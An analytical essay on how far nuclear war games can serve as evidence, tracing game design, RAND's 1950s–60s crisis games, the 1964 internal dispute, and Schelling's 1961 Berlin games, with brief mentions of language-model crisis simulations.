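# War games as substitute evidence in nuclear strategy

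## What war games are and why nuclear strategy relied on them

States have used nuclear weapons in only one war. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, when no other country had any, so Japan could not retaliate with its own. Nuclear-armed states have confronted one another many times since, most famously over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, but none has fired a nuclear weapon at another. Historians can therefore study how leaders behave in crises that could lead to nuclear war, but they have no case of what two nuclear powers do after one of them has fired. The nuclear analysts Panda and Reddie (2026) call this the "0-n problem" in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*.

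Governments had to plan for such a war all the same. They had to decide how many weapons to buy, what to promise their allies and what orders to leave with commanders, and each decision depended on a guess about how the other side would react. War games became one of the main ways to make that guess. A war game is a structured exercise in which people make decisions that affect what happens next in an invented conflict. Two Prussians, von Reiswitz and his son, developed the modern form in the 1820s to represent battlefield tactics, and other armies soon copied it. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked for the US Air Force, adapted it to crises between nuclear powers. Jones (1985) recalls in *On Free-Form Gaming* that RAND did this because the war games of the time left out politics, while the political games left out military force. He helped the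 strategist Thomas Schelling develop a format that included both.

In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1964) explain why RAND wanted an alternative to studying history or writing stories about future wars. A historian can describe what a leader did, but is badly placed to judge what the leader ought to have done with the time and information available. The writer of an imaginary crisis makes up the behaviour of both sides and so can never be surprised by either. In a game, a live opponent controls the other side and can surprise the player. This argument favours games over the other substitutes, but does not establish how closely they resemble real crises. Averch and Lavin themselves thought that no amount of imagination in a game could make up for the surprises of real life.

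The format has changed little since. In 2025 the MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games* included a two-day simulated crisis for 30 participants in four teams, representing the US, European and Russian governments and private companies.

### How a game runs

An invented crisis will illustrate the parts of a war game. Most of the procedure comes from Jones, who had by then run and played such games for about thirty years.

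The organisers first write a scenario describing the crisis and how it came about. Jones advises setting it between six months and two years ahead, so that new problems can arise but the players' knowledge still applies. Suppose that Red and Blue are nuclear powers, and that eighteen months from now Red has landed troops on an island belonging to a small ally of Blue. The ally's garrison still holds the harbour. Each side receives its own version of the scenario and a fact book listing the forces it can command.

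The blue team plays one's own side and the red team plays the adversary. Each team usually represents the top leadership of a country. Jones found that teams of three to fifteen worked best, since in teams of twenty some people hardly contributed. The organisers form the control team, which plays everyone and everything else (the island's government, Blue's other allies, the intelligence services, the weather) and rules on the results of moves.

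The teams then deliberate in separate rooms while the game clock is stopped. A move is a written paper containing orders to the forces and agencies the team controls, messages to other governments, and orders that take effect only if a specified event occurs. In the example, Blue sends supply ships to the garrison under naval escort. It also sends Red a private note offering talks once the troops have left, and it orders the escort to return fire if anyone attacks. Red moves at the same time, without seeing Blue's move, and lays mines outside the harbour.

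The control team now works out the combined result of the moves in the two papers, a process called adjudication. It must decide, for example, whether an escort ship that hits a mine sinks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) distinguishes four methods. In free adjudication the organisers use their own judgement. In rigid adjudication they apply rules and data fixed beforehand, and in semi-rigid adjudication they do the same but may overrule the result. In consensual adjudication the players and organisers agree on the outcome. Suppose the control team judges the ship to be crippled, with forty dead. It moves the clock on by a day and a half and writes a new description of the situation for each side. Blue reads about the casualties but cannot tell whether Red laid the mines before or after receiving the note. Red reads the note and learns that a second Blue squadron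 has put to sea. This completes one cycle, which takes the players three or four hours and the control team about as long again. A typical game has three or four cycles.

Blue's next move may depend on whether the ship sinks, and practitioners disagree about who or what should decide. Jones wanted the control team to settle every uncertainty by asking what was plausible and what served the study's purpose, and he advised against using chance. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that chance must feature in a war game, and warns that organisers who steer towards average results can hide how badly a plan would fare with bad luck. Free adjudication also gives organisers considerable unseen power. Tecott (2022) observes in *Article Review 157* that adjudicators work under time pressure, have their own aims, and sometimes push a game in the direction they want.

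In the second cycle Blue bombs the port from which the minelayers sailed. This is escalation, an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict. Averch and Lavin describe blue teams that split over whether to raise the pressure by the smallest possible steps or by jumps too large for the other side to predict. Red, meanwhile, is losing control of the island, and somebody on the red team proposes firing one small nuclear weapon at the approaching squadron. That would cross the nuclear threshold, the point at which a conflict passes from conventional to nuclear weapons. It would be limited nuclear use, the use of a few nuclear weapons, meant to stop the enemy without starting an all-out exchange. Nobody knows whether a real enemy would stop, but if the red team fires, the blue team has to decide whether to.

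After the last move, the players explain their decisions in a debrief. A red player might say that her team took Blue's private note as a sign of weakness because it contained no threat, while the blue team had thought it generous. The move papers would show what each team did but not these interpretations, so Panda and Reddie regard the debrief as essential, especially when a game has only one or two runs (complete plays). The organisers then write an after-action report describing the game and what they concluded from it.

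### Scripts, computers and game theory

The island crisis is an example of free play, in which players choose their own moves. In a scripted exercise, the organisers fix the course of events beforehand, so the escort would hit its mine at ten o'clock on the first morning whether or not Blue had sent it to the harbour. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* distinguishes exercises from war games by purpose: exercises generally test how well people follow plans and procedures, while war games encourage them to make their own decisions.

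Actual games often mix the two. NATO's own guidance allows scripted events inside a war game to put pressure on players, and the UK Ministry of Defence describes a range from open-ended stories to wholly predetermined ones. A reader of an after-action report therefore needs to find out which events the players could have changed, because the game's label reveals little about this. If Red fires a nuclear weapon because the script requires it, the game is no evidence that a country in Red's position would fire, though it may still be evidence about how people respond to nuclear use. Jones identified a subtler version of the problem, in which a control team leaves its players formally free but gives them a situation with only one reasonable way out. He considered this a waste of the players.

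The word "exercise" is also ambiguous. Unlike a war game, a military exercise moves real forces and equipment, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Defense Analysis* (2023). A tabletop exercise, despite its name, is a discussion-based game that moves no forces. Players in assigned roles talk through their response to a developing crisis, and the game may be freely played or heavily scripted.

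A war game can use computers and still be a war game. For instance, a program may calculate how many aircraft survive a raid and send the answer to the control team. If the program also chooses the moves, NATO Allied Command Transformation classes the exercise as computer analysis, not a war game. Panda and Reddie make a similar objection to games between language models, which in their view provide data about language models.

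Game theory is even further from war gaming, though Schelling's work in both fields has helped to blur the difference. It is a branch of mathematics in which the analyst specifies the players, their options and how much each values every outcome, then derives what they would choose if they pursued those values consistently. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) model the Cuban missile crisis this way. In their model, a threat is a rule for responding to the other side that would hurt both sides if carried out. Their numerical results suggest that the crisis came very close to the brink. Nobody plays the game, and the conclusion follows from the values and probabilities the analyst has put in. In a war game, the players show what they value through their choices, and the organisers may be quite wrong about those values beforehand.

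### Four uses, and four kinds of substitute

*Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) already described several benefits of games: they could educate, test a strategy before it was tried in reality, and reveal problems for research. Handbooks now usually divide games into those that give players experience and those that give analysts information. That division is too coarse for nuclear strategy, where people have used games to forecast outcomes, find flaws in plans, study how people decide, and teach or persuade. The game substitutes for something different in each of these uses.

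Using the island crisis to make a forecast means claiming that real governments would probably do what the players did. The game then substitutes for a record of past nuclear wars, which would have shown how often a single shot led to a general exchange. Practitioners mostly refuse to make this claim. Averch and Lavin wrote that their games "do not serve predictive purposes", Jones said much the same twenty years later, and both the British and the NATO handbooks agree. The British handbook adds that a war game can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. It also mentions some evidence that role play predicts decisions in conflicts better than a single expert or game theory does. This is consistent with the warning, because role play could outperform weak alternatives and still predict poorly.

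Tecott thinks the disclaimers go too far. If many runs of a well-designed game show what makes people escalate, the results should change our estimate of how likely escalation is, even if they cannot be used to predict how a particular crisis will end. Jones similarly accepted rough counts of how often a development recurred across a series of games, provided somebody had first checked each finding against knowledge of real life. In the nuclear case, nobody can make that check for what happens after the first shot, because there is no real experience of it.

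Finding flaws in a plan requires much less. One run of a game may be enough, because it can supply a counterexample. If Blue's plan depends on the harbour, and the game reveals that the navy and the ally each expected the other to clear the mines, the plan is flawed whatever Red would really have done. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of Major General Grierson of the British Army, who in 1905 spent five months on a game about a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had envisaged 42 ships carrying the army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. Planners could compare that finding with the actual supply of ships. The ministry also credits Grierson with anticipating Germany's plan of attack, but that was a forecast, and a single success picked out afterwards is weak evidence that games can forecast.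 Planners can check some parts of a nuclear plan, such as how long an order takes to reach a submarine, but they cannot check others, such as whether the enemy will stop after the first explosion.

A researcher studying how people make decisions treats the game as a sample of human behaviour. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend games for studying rare events and subjects on which evidence is hard to observe, and nuclear crises fit both descriptions. The researcher might run the island crisis forty times, delivering Blue's note to Red publicly in half of the runs and privately in the rest. Interpreting any difference in the results requires assessing both internal and external validity. Internal validity is how far we can attribute a result within a game to its claimed cause. External validity is how far behaviour in a game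 tells us about behaviour in a real crisis.

Improving one of the two tends to weaken the other. A long game full of arguments and events may feel more like a crisis, but it makes the effect of the note harder to isolate. Jones pointed out that players who return for another run have learned from the last one, and new players bring different ideas, so he thought strict comparison between free-play games impossible. Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors argue that war games have greater external validity than surveys, because players deal with one another, live with the consequences of their choices and are often officials or officers themselves. Tecott grants that this may make games better than surveys, but she calls it a leap to conclude that players would behave as real leaders do when cities and millions of lives are at stake.

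War games are used in teaching because no serving official has experience of managing a nuclear war. A game lets some of them practise for a few days. The players seem to have valued this use most. *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965) reports answers from 82 of the 148 people who had taken part in nine games at M.I.T. since 1958. As a group, they ranked teaching and training first among gaming's uses, policy planning second and research third. Nearly two thirds described their involvement as extreme or intense. About 70 per cent said they had learned something, though this was mostly a sharper awareness of things they already knew. Among the research and planning uses, they gave the highest mark, 4.2 out of 6, to discovering policy alternatives that nobody had anticipated.

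An experience as vivid as that can also persuade, whether or not the scenario was sound. Grierson's game changed British planning partly because one of its organisers made sure that the results came up in Parliament. Some of the MIT players worried about the effect on themselves, and the danger they mentioned most often was that a game would narrow a policymaker's imagination in a similar real crisis. Tecott describes how a game's purpose shapes its design. A designer who wants players to leave with a healthy fear that conventional fighting could turn nuclear may build a very different game from one who wants to measure what affects that risk. If players leave the first kind of game convinced that such wars go nuclear, their conviction partly reflects what the designer believed.

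## RAND's crisis games and the 1964 dispute over what they prove

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND each built a game called the Cold War Game. The mathematicians' version reduced international politics to quantities, and its players went to nuclear war several times. The social scientists responded with a free-play game that had few fixed rules, and its players never used a nuclear weapon. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the political scientist John Emery reconstructs both games from RAND's archives. He argues that the second game's realism made players feel the weight of their decisions, and so hold back. If he is right, realistic games are better evidence about nuclear decisions than abstract ones.

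### The mathematicians' game

Alexander Mood and Olaf Helmer, two of the main designers, wanted to test strategies with a game in which one player followed a fixed strategy for the United States and the others reacted as other countries would. The outcome was supposed to predict where the strategy would lead. The game had to be repeatable, so it needed fixed rules and few variables. Helmer was content for political experts to help set up the model, but he wanted no intuitive judgement during play. He described the player as "something like an analogue computer", which takes in stimuli and produces strategic decisions.

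Over two weeks of play, the players jointly managed nineteen countries with simple economies of five commodities. Each player represented a centre of power rather than a single country, and could gain control of more countries as the game went on. Players negotiated trade and alliances, and used underground organisations to sabotage armies, call strikes and overthrow governments. They could also acquire foreign bases and fight with conventional or atomic weapons. They tracked all this with chips and pegs on boards that the other players could see.

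A rule sheet from 1955 lists the effects of a hydrogen-bomb attack. If nobody had hit the attacker so far that year, or the target the year before, the target lost 50 per cent of its capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its forces. Otherwise it lost 30, 15 and 15 per cent. The sheet also has a third level of attack, in which the target always lost 60, 40 and 30 per cent. A quarter of the target's effective population spent the next year on emergency service. If a country suffered several attacks in one year, only the worst counted.

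Emery reports how two runs ended. In an early one, according to minutes from May 1954, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, "a synthetic Middle East", then occupied them both. The last run started in the players' present and covered about two years of game time before atomic war broke out. The players' reasons are unknown. The play was recorded in full, but when Emery did his research, RAND no longer had a machine that could play the 1954 recordings.

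The only political scientist among the players complained that the game left no room for real political action. Helmer answered that it had been full of threats, bribes and subversion. He answered the wider charge that the game was unrealistic by saying that nobody had aimed at realism, at least in detail. That would be a fair defence of a teaching exercise but is a poor one for a game meant to predict the results of American strategy, because Helmer's own argument depended on the other players reacting roughly as real countries would. RAND rightly came to regard the game as educational and drew no firm conclusions from it about how governments would act.

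### The social scientists' game

Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier, Joseph Goldsen and Victor Hunt, of RAND's social science division, thought that culture, psychology and politics mattered most in international relations and that nobody could quantify them. They therefore built their game around players who knew the countries concerned.

The players represented the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and several Western European countries. They submitted dated moves in writing to referees, sometimes adding their reasons and what they expected to happen. The referees rejected moves that a player's government could not have made, though players could dispute these rulings. The referees also decided how much the other side learned of a move, and could leak part of it or a false version. They could return the game to an earlier move and continue from a different choice. A separate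 Committee on Nature introduced events that no government controlled, such as famines, technical discoveries and the deaths of important people. In later games the control team did the work of both the referees and the committee.

The Soviet and European teams had to do what they judged their governments would do. The American team could follow whatever strategy it thought best, regardless of existing policy or domestic politics, because the designers wanted to try a wide range of American strategies.

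RAND ran the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two runs lasted a few days each and were largely for working out the design. The third took four weeks in the summer of 1955, and a dozen staff spent about half their time on it. For the fourth, three senior State Department diplomats joined RAND's specialists, and the thirteen team members worked on it almost full time for a month.

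In the play that Emery describes, the Soviet team modernised its forces while pursuing a "peaceful" foreign policy and avoiding any dramatically aggressive move. This caused more trouble in the Western alliance than a threat might have. The American and European players began to question the whole plan for a war in Europe, and the Europeans would not pay for new weapons until somebody convinced them that the weapons would make sense in future. The French team's unstable government and shifting commitments exasperated the Americans. These arguments led to an analysis of the conditions under which the United States might share nuclear weapons with its allies, which the organisers considered one of the game's most useful results.

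The players did not use nuclear weapons in any run. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote in 1958 that the players had acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility". Players who had called in print for bold policies and accused Western leaders of timidity were usually just as cautious when they had to make the decisions themselves.

### Why only one game went nuclear

To explain the difference, Emery argues that detailed roles and a recognisable world led the social scientists' players to imagine the consequences of their moves for other people. This engaged their moral intuitions, even though the archive contains no explicit moral argument from either game. The mathematicians' players saw only percentages, so they could fire without feeling much. Emery reasons that something other than fear of retaliation or self-interest must have restrained the social scientists' players, because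 if those motives were enough, both groups should have held back.

The elimination fails because self-interest favoured different choices in the two games. Under the mathematicians' 1955 rules, a country that struck first could destroy 30 per cent of its rival's forces. The rival, having been attacked that year, could destroy only 15 per cent in return, unless it had access to the third level of attack. And since only the worst attack in a year counted, a country that had already taken a heavy blow had little to fear from more bombs before the year was out. A player with no feelings either way about striking first might well have seen it as the better move. This explanation is also incomplete, because the run that opened with hydrogen bombs took place before the date on the rule sheet, and the earlier rules may have been different. But if the rules did reward a first strike, the players'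 decision to make one does not show that they lacked moral feeling.

The social scientists' rules, by contrast, discouraged players from opening with a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet team was told to behave as the Soviet government would, and in 1955 that government was not attacking anyone with hydrogen bombs. A player who wanted to open with one would first have had to convince a referee. Because Soviet policy was quiet, the Americans in the recorded play also never had to choose between using a nuclear weapon and losing an army or an ally. Their restraint is therefore little evidence of what they would have done under that pressure.

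The players also differed. One game drew on mathematicians and the other on area specialists and diplomats, who may have been more cautious in any format. The social scientists had criticized the mathematicians' game as unrealistic before playing their own, so they had a reason to show what serious play looked like. There were also very few runs; two of the social scientists' four were brief trials, and the same people played repeatedly. To isolate the effect of realism, RAND would have had to give both games to similar players, or put the hydrogen-bomb table into the free-play game and see whether anyone used it.

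The evidence about emotion is also lopsided. Davison and the designers described how their own players felt, but without the recordings nobody can say how the mathematicians' players felt. Emery admits that it is "not certain why" those players crossed the nuclear threshold so readily, and says they may have been uncommitted or deliberately pushing the limits of the game. He says only that abstraction "may have led" them to disengage. Yet the comparison is much too confounded to be a strong test of how such assumptions shape decisions, as he calls it elsewhere in the article.

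A realistic scenario does not necessarily make players behave more realistically, either. *Wargames as Data* (2023) warns that players tend to caricature scenarios that resemble the real world, and gives this as a good reason to invent countries. The French team might have been an accurate portrait of the France of 1956 or a RAND specialist's caricature of it. Goldsen thought the game had reproduced the tensions of the alliance "almost all too well", but he had helped design it and played on the American team.

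Two games on the same subject, from the same institution and within two years of each other, produced opposite results on whether nuclear weapons would be used. An observer who had seen only one of them could have drawn a confident but unjustified conclusion about how ready governments were to use them.

Robert Specht, a RAND mathematician, worried about the trade-off between realism and repeatability while his colleagues were designing their game, and nobody at RAND resolved it. Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, still reported complaints that nobody could replicate free-form games, and that rigid games often lacked substance and kept players from exploring anything the designers had not included.

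### Three European crises

The social scientists' format spread to the State Department and MIT, and RAND continued to use free play. RAND's next important set of games is more informative about design, because Averch and Lavin examined how the design had affected the players in their 1964 memorandum. The three games dealt with invented European crises set between 1966 and 1969, and players could escalate to tactical nuclear weapons or general war. William Jones designed the procedures. Helmer took part in at least one of the games, as did Robert Levine, a RAND analyst who criticised the whole method in 1964.

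The North Flank Exercise took two afternoons. The five-person blue and red teams met separately for about an hour, then gathered in one room, where each revealed its plans in front of the other. An hour was too short for five people to agree, and the team captains did not like to impose a view. Each side also planned its next secret move with unrealistically good knowledge of the other's thinking, and the teams had no proper way to negotiate.

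For the Central Front Exercise, Jones extended the play to five mornings and made the captains responsible for a single decision, which they generally reached by a vote. The teams could now send each other messages, which the control team screened. The control team also placed a member in each room to write down the arguments and the minority views. The teams had to commit to plans for a future period that the control team chose, and they objected that a real government would keep revising such plans as news came in.

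In the two-week South Flank Exercise, Blue and Red met on alternate mornings, which gave them time to look things up and respond to each other's moves. Jones divided the blue team into a political section (a President and a Secretary of State) and a subordinate military section (a Secretary of Defense and a Chief of Staff). Averch and Lavin were happiest with this version, but the military section saw Red only through the control team and its political superiors, and the political section could not get military information quickly enough. The red team had no internal roles.

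Averch and Lavin kept the detailed results for later reports, but they explain why the crises escalated. The pressure to escalate came partly from the choice of location. In all three crises, the United States (Blue) was the weaker side locally but had publicly promised to defend the area. Blue would not negotiate until Red restored the previous situation, because it expected Red to use any ceasefire to consolidate its gains. Red offered only a ceasefire followed by talks about restoring the previous situation. Blue escalated when Red did not give way.

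The restrictions on communication made this worse. Real governments can send ambassadors, use agents they can later disown, and find out informally what a threatening note was supposed to mean. The players had only formal notes and a "hot line", both routed through the control team. A note without a military move therefore tended to look weak, and so did an attempt to calm things down. A team that waited often lost options it wanted to keep. Each side used force to make its messages credible, and the other side read the force as a willingness to go further.

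The control team added to the confusion because it also played every other country, with full knowledge of both sides' plans. It could do little with these countries except describe them as silent or wavering. During the South Flank Exercise, it told Blue that an important country had not answered a diplomatic note, and told Red that the same country's loyalties were wavering. Blue acted on this silence, and Red signalled that it was ready to accept Blue's terms. The crisis might have ended there, but the control team then had the country behave in a way that kept the game going. The exercise therefore should not be counted as a crisis that diplomacy failed to stop, since it continued because of the organisers' decision.

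Finally, each team settled into a simple rule of conduct. Red matched whatever Blue did, or did slightly less. This required no calculation about the adversary, and it suited players who could not reproduce how Soviet leaders thought. Blue began with small steps, but when Red matched them, Blue stopped testing Red's intentions and jumped to much greater violence. Averch and Lavin thought the result was often too little pressure at low levels of violence and too much at high levels. They doubted that the real Soviet Union was so mechanical. It had not responded to American pressure during the Cuban missile crisis by putting pressure on Berlin, although it could have.

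Averch and Lavin thought real escalation might well be slower, because governments have more diplomatic options at each level of violence, but they left open whether it would also stop at a lower level. They declined to make predictions, and also judged crisis games in general to be "doubtful sources, of themselves, of conclusions on crisis phenomena". They pointed out that players lack the knowledge and experience of officials, and that nobody in a game obstructs or quietly dilutes a President's decision, as happens in real governments. They also held that no game can reproduce the emotions of a real crisis. This is a problem for Emery's explanation, which requires the emotions in a game to resemble real ones at least in kind. Averch and Lavin thought researchers could still use games to produce theories, compare the play with real crises, and test the theories by other means.

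The memorandum is less cautious at the end. It reports that the games "consistently suggested" the importance of building up local forces quickly, and it recommends crisis gaming as a tool for planning what forces to buy. But the scenarios had put Blue at a local military disadvantage from the beginning, so its players were almost certain to want more troops. The agreement between the three games adds little, since they shared a designer, several players and many restrictions. The more specific requirements are stronger evidence, because the Air Force could check each of them against what it actually had. The players found that they needed improvised air defences, faster supply and heavy equipment stored near the likely battlefields.

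### Levine, Schelling and Jones

While Averch and Lavin were finishing their memorandum, or soon afterwards, their colleagues argued over whether RAND should do this kind of research at all. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) describes how Levine, Thomas Schelling and Jones circulated drafts on the subject through RAND's internal mail in 1964. Levine thought the issues were still relevant a generation later and had the exchange republished as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

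Levine objected that the scenarios were "ersatz history", far removed from present events, and that the players were "ersatz people", who did not share the characteristics of the leaders they represented. He concluded that games were biased even as a source of hypotheses. He went further than Averch and Lavin, who distrusted games as a source of conclusions but thought them good at suggesting what to study.

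Jones defended the scenarios by arguing that a game could start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. He wrote that the Arab-Israeli conflict and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus would probably both continue in 1970. He was right about both, but he made these forecasts by reading the news. They help to show that a scenario can be plausible, but leave open whether the players' moves are plausible too. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran political games at MIT, later added that whoever writes the scenario has already made the controlling prediction, since the players have no say in the situation they face.

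Jones did not claim that such games were a perfect guide to future forces and weapons, but he said that he could think of worse procedures, such as refighting the last war, and knew of no other that gave him even this limited confidence. Averch and Lavin had similarly remarked that every method of studying crises has comparable limits. This is a good argument for playing games as well as reading history, but it does not help someone decide how far to trust a particular result, because the best available evidence may still be too weak to act on.

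The objection about the players is harder to answer. Averch and Lavin conceded it when they blamed Red's tit-for-tat partly on the team's inability to simulate Soviet values, and they suggested recruiting specialists on the Soviet Union. The social scientists had already done so in 1956, with a Soviet team of a diplomat and two RAND specialists. This probably improved the play, but the players were still Americans, and nobody had a record of Soviet nuclear decisions to compare with their decisions.

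Levine also worried that games could mislead the people who play them and read about them. Players spend days on one possible crisis and no time on the others, so a merely plausible scenario can come to seem probable. He also warned that if a report words a game's result in a way that could be mistaken for a confirmed policy conclusion, there is a substantial chance that someone will make that mistake.

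The literature on RAND's own games supports his point. Emery suggested that abstraction may have made players in the mathematicians' games more willing to fire, based on a few runs in the 1950s. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of military decisions by language models, correctly reports this as a hypothesis but says it concerns "computer-assisted" games. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) goes further, stating that Emery "showed" that computer-assisted war gaming can lead to more nuclear use. The players moved pegs on boards, and Emery expressly contrasts this physical play with the computer games that RAND developed later.

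In his reply, Schelling defended games on different grounds, arguing that separating the sides can produce misunderstandings, dares, intimidation and uncertainty about what the other side has already done, which a lone analyst imagining both sides cannot. He defined a game as having at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows the other's plans or can directly find out what it has decided. The North Flank Exercise would barely meet this definition because its seminars were open.

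He illustrated this with a picture containing a hidden face. The person who drew the face cannot judge how hard it is to find, because he cannot help seeing it, and can only find out by showing the picture to somebody else. A government that sends a signal of restraint has the same difficulty judging how clear the signal is to others. Schelling made the general point in a 1987 chapter, which the blog post *Thomas Schelling: A Person Cannot Draw Up a List of Things* (2020) discusses. He wrote that however rigorous or imaginative a person is, he cannot draw up "a list of things that would never occur to him".

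Levine's objections do not refute this claim, because it requires only that the players be other people, not that they resemble Soviet leaders. If Blue's carefully moderate signal baffles a red team of RAND analysts, who share Blue's language and training, Blue has good reason not to count on Moscow understanding it. But Soviet officials might still miss a signal that the analysts understand at once.

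Schelling's argument shows that a game can generate surprises, but not how common those surprises would be in reality. In the South Flank Exercise, Blue and Red both misread the silent country, a useful reminder of how much people will infer from an unanswered note. But the control team had given the two sides different reports and decided later what was true, so the exercise can't show how often governments with embassies there would make the same mistake.

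Levine is right that games are biased even as a source of hypotheses, but the harm depends on whether anyone can test the hypotheses afterwards. Nobody can test a hypothesis about how an enemy would respond to a first nuclear explosion, so the game's bias stays in the conclusion. Brewer (1974) reviewed the method's prospects for forecasting in *Gaming* and still listed ways of validating games among the problems that needed research.

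## The Berlin games of 1961 and officials' reluctance to use nuclear weapons

In 1961, three years before he defended crisis games against Levine, Schelling ran games on Berlin for the Kennedy administration. He had expected the confrontation to move quickly to the brink of nuclear war, but he could barely keep it going for a weekend. The political scientist Reid Pauly later found the same reluctance to use nuclear weapons in the records of 26 American games, which he used to study why no country has done so in war since 1945.

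### A conference on long-range planning

In 1961 roughly twelve thousand American, British and French troops were stationed in West Berlin, deep inside communist East Germany. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was pressing the Western powers to give up their position there, and in June he gave President Kennedy until the end of the year to reach an agreement. Nearly 30,000 East Germans were escaping through the city each month. In August the East German government sealed the border and began to build the Berlin Wall.

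In *Living in the Question?*, Gould (2003) published the transcripts of a Harvard study group on the Berlin crisis. At its meeting in November 1988, Schelling and Allen Ferguson, the RAND colleague who had designed the games with him, explained how the games came about. Schelling disliked RAND's games of limited war because the organisers decided beforehand which weapons the players could use. He thought the two sides in Korea had discovered the limits as they fought, and he wanted players to do the same. He first tried this at MIT, in a game about Iran that included Walt Rostow. In July 1961 Rostow, by then working in the White House, and the Pentagon official Charles Hitch suggested over dinner that Schelling do something similar for Berlin.

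The Pentagon paid for the game and kept it quiet. In *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*, a memorandum of 22 August 1961, Assistant Secretary of Defense Paul Nitze warned that misinterpretations of the game could do serious damage inside and outside the government. He gave the game the cover title "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning". His list of proposed participants included McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, but it does not show who attended. Schelling remembered Carl Kaysen of the White House staff as a player, and put most of the players at about the level of deputy assistant secretary. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, also played, according to the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming*.

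RAND ran the first game from 8 to 11 September. The archive's entry for the *BERLIN CRISIS Game* (1961) lists two teams of about four players, four moves and free adjudication. It also lists a memorandum from a second game, held from 29 September to 1 October at Camp David, the President's country retreat.

Nitze's memorandum describes the usual cycle of simultaneous written moves and adjudication. The scenario began with a military step imminent or already under way. In each paper, a team set out its immediate moves and how it would react to various responses from the other side. After the fourth session, the opposing teams read everything each other had written. All three teams then judged separately how the crisis would have ended before meeting to discuss it.

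The players were to find the best strategy for their side's objectives, not to predict or imitate what the real Soviet or American government would do. Nitze did not expect the game to predict outcomes or test policies, because it had too many arbitrary elements and a single experience "could not prove much". He wanted the players to agree beforehand not to take the course of events too seriously. He thought the game was useful as practice in conveying intentions through military action and reading the enemy's intentions.

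By Schneider's account, the September game ended close to where it had begun. There had been some conventional violence but no nuclear war, and both sides thought they had won. Schelling and Ferguson remembered even less fighting. Schelling said the control team had never got Red to mobilise or take military action, and the result that most struck Ferguson was "our inability to get a fight started". They were recalling more than one game after 27 years, so the accounts may describe different weekends. The third and fourth moves of both teams survive in the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-62 Final Report*, which is named after another game but describes this one, so historians should be able to settle the question.

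### Why the crisis kept dying down

Schelling originally meant to study Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. He assumed that a war over Berlin would go nuclear so quickly that the important decisions would be made at the command's headquarters in Omaha. He and Ferguson asked officers there how they would respond to a warning that might be false. But he told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that after many games nothing much had ever happened at the headquarters. The players became so absorbed in their moves in Europe that the designers almost forgot about the bombers.

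The control team tried hard to make trouble by feeding each side false information about the other and staging accidents and garbled messages, but it rarely provoked anything. Schelling told the Harvard group that without this interference he would have had to send everyone home at noon on Saturday.

He gave WGBH two explanations. The first was that people who reach high positions in the US government are cautious, and even in a game would not do what they considered reckless in real life. The second was that they assumed Soviet leaders were much like themselves. The two reinforce each other, because a player who does not expect an attack has less reason to read a troop movement as the start of one.

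Schelling also said that both governments had long behaved as though American and Soviet soldiers must never shoot at each other, so red teams preferred to confront the Americans with East German troops. This gave the players a conspicuous line to stay behind long before they came close to using nuclear weapons. Ferguson could not remember any team discussing whether to use one. If his memory is right, the Berlin players stopped well short of having to decide, rather than considering nuclear use and rejecting it.

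Ash Carter, who later became US secretary of defense, suggested at the Harvard meeting that the games seemed calm partly because of timing. Each team mixed tough moves with mild ones, but the tough ones took longer to play out. The opponents therefore saw the mild moves first and thought the other side conciliatory, while each team was pleased with its own firmness. His account fits Ferguson's recollection that moves that seemed tough to the team making them looked very mild to the control team. It also means that a game covering only a few days might have ended before the more dangerous moves took effect.

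Carter's other complaint was that the red team consisted of Americans playing Americans. Schelling replied that officials such as Nitze, when they played Red, did what they thought a wise Soviet leader would do. In his view, they had shown that "deep down in their hearts" they did not believe the Soviets were as bold as the officials' own speeches claimed. This finding would be valuable if sound, since officials had few other occasions to reveal a difference between their speeches and their beliefs. But Nitze's instructions had told the teams to look for the best strategy, not to imitate the Soviet government. An official could therefore have played Red cautiously because he thought caution was wise in Moscow's position, while still believing that Khrushchev was a gambler.

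The organisers could not easily make the red team bolder either. One member of the Harvard group asked why they had not told the red team that it would lose unless it got the Americans out of Berlin. Schelling would have liked to, but he thought sensible people would refuse to play seriously for a goal that put the whole Soviet Union at risk. Red teams that were ordered to attack tended to object that the Soviets were not so stupid. The players therefore would not represent the adversary that Washington most feared. Schelling's second explanation may well be right about what American officials assumed, but the games could not show whether the assumption was true.

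It is also unclear how much the restraint had to do with nuclear weapons. When asked at Harvard, Schelling said that "some conflagration" would probably have broken out if the games had excluded nuclear weapons. Later in the meeting, he said that the players would have behaved no differently if the worst possible outcome had been a large conventional war, because a million casualties frightened them enough. These answers are hard to reconcile. Running the scenario again without nuclear weapons would have been the obvious test, but he did not mention trying it. Ferguson nevertheless came to believe that deterrence had worked in the game and was working in the real world.

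In late October, a few weeks after the second game, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Berlin Wall, and the confrontation ended without a battle. This outcome is consistent with the games, but it is equally consistent with almost any theory in which governments usually avoid war.

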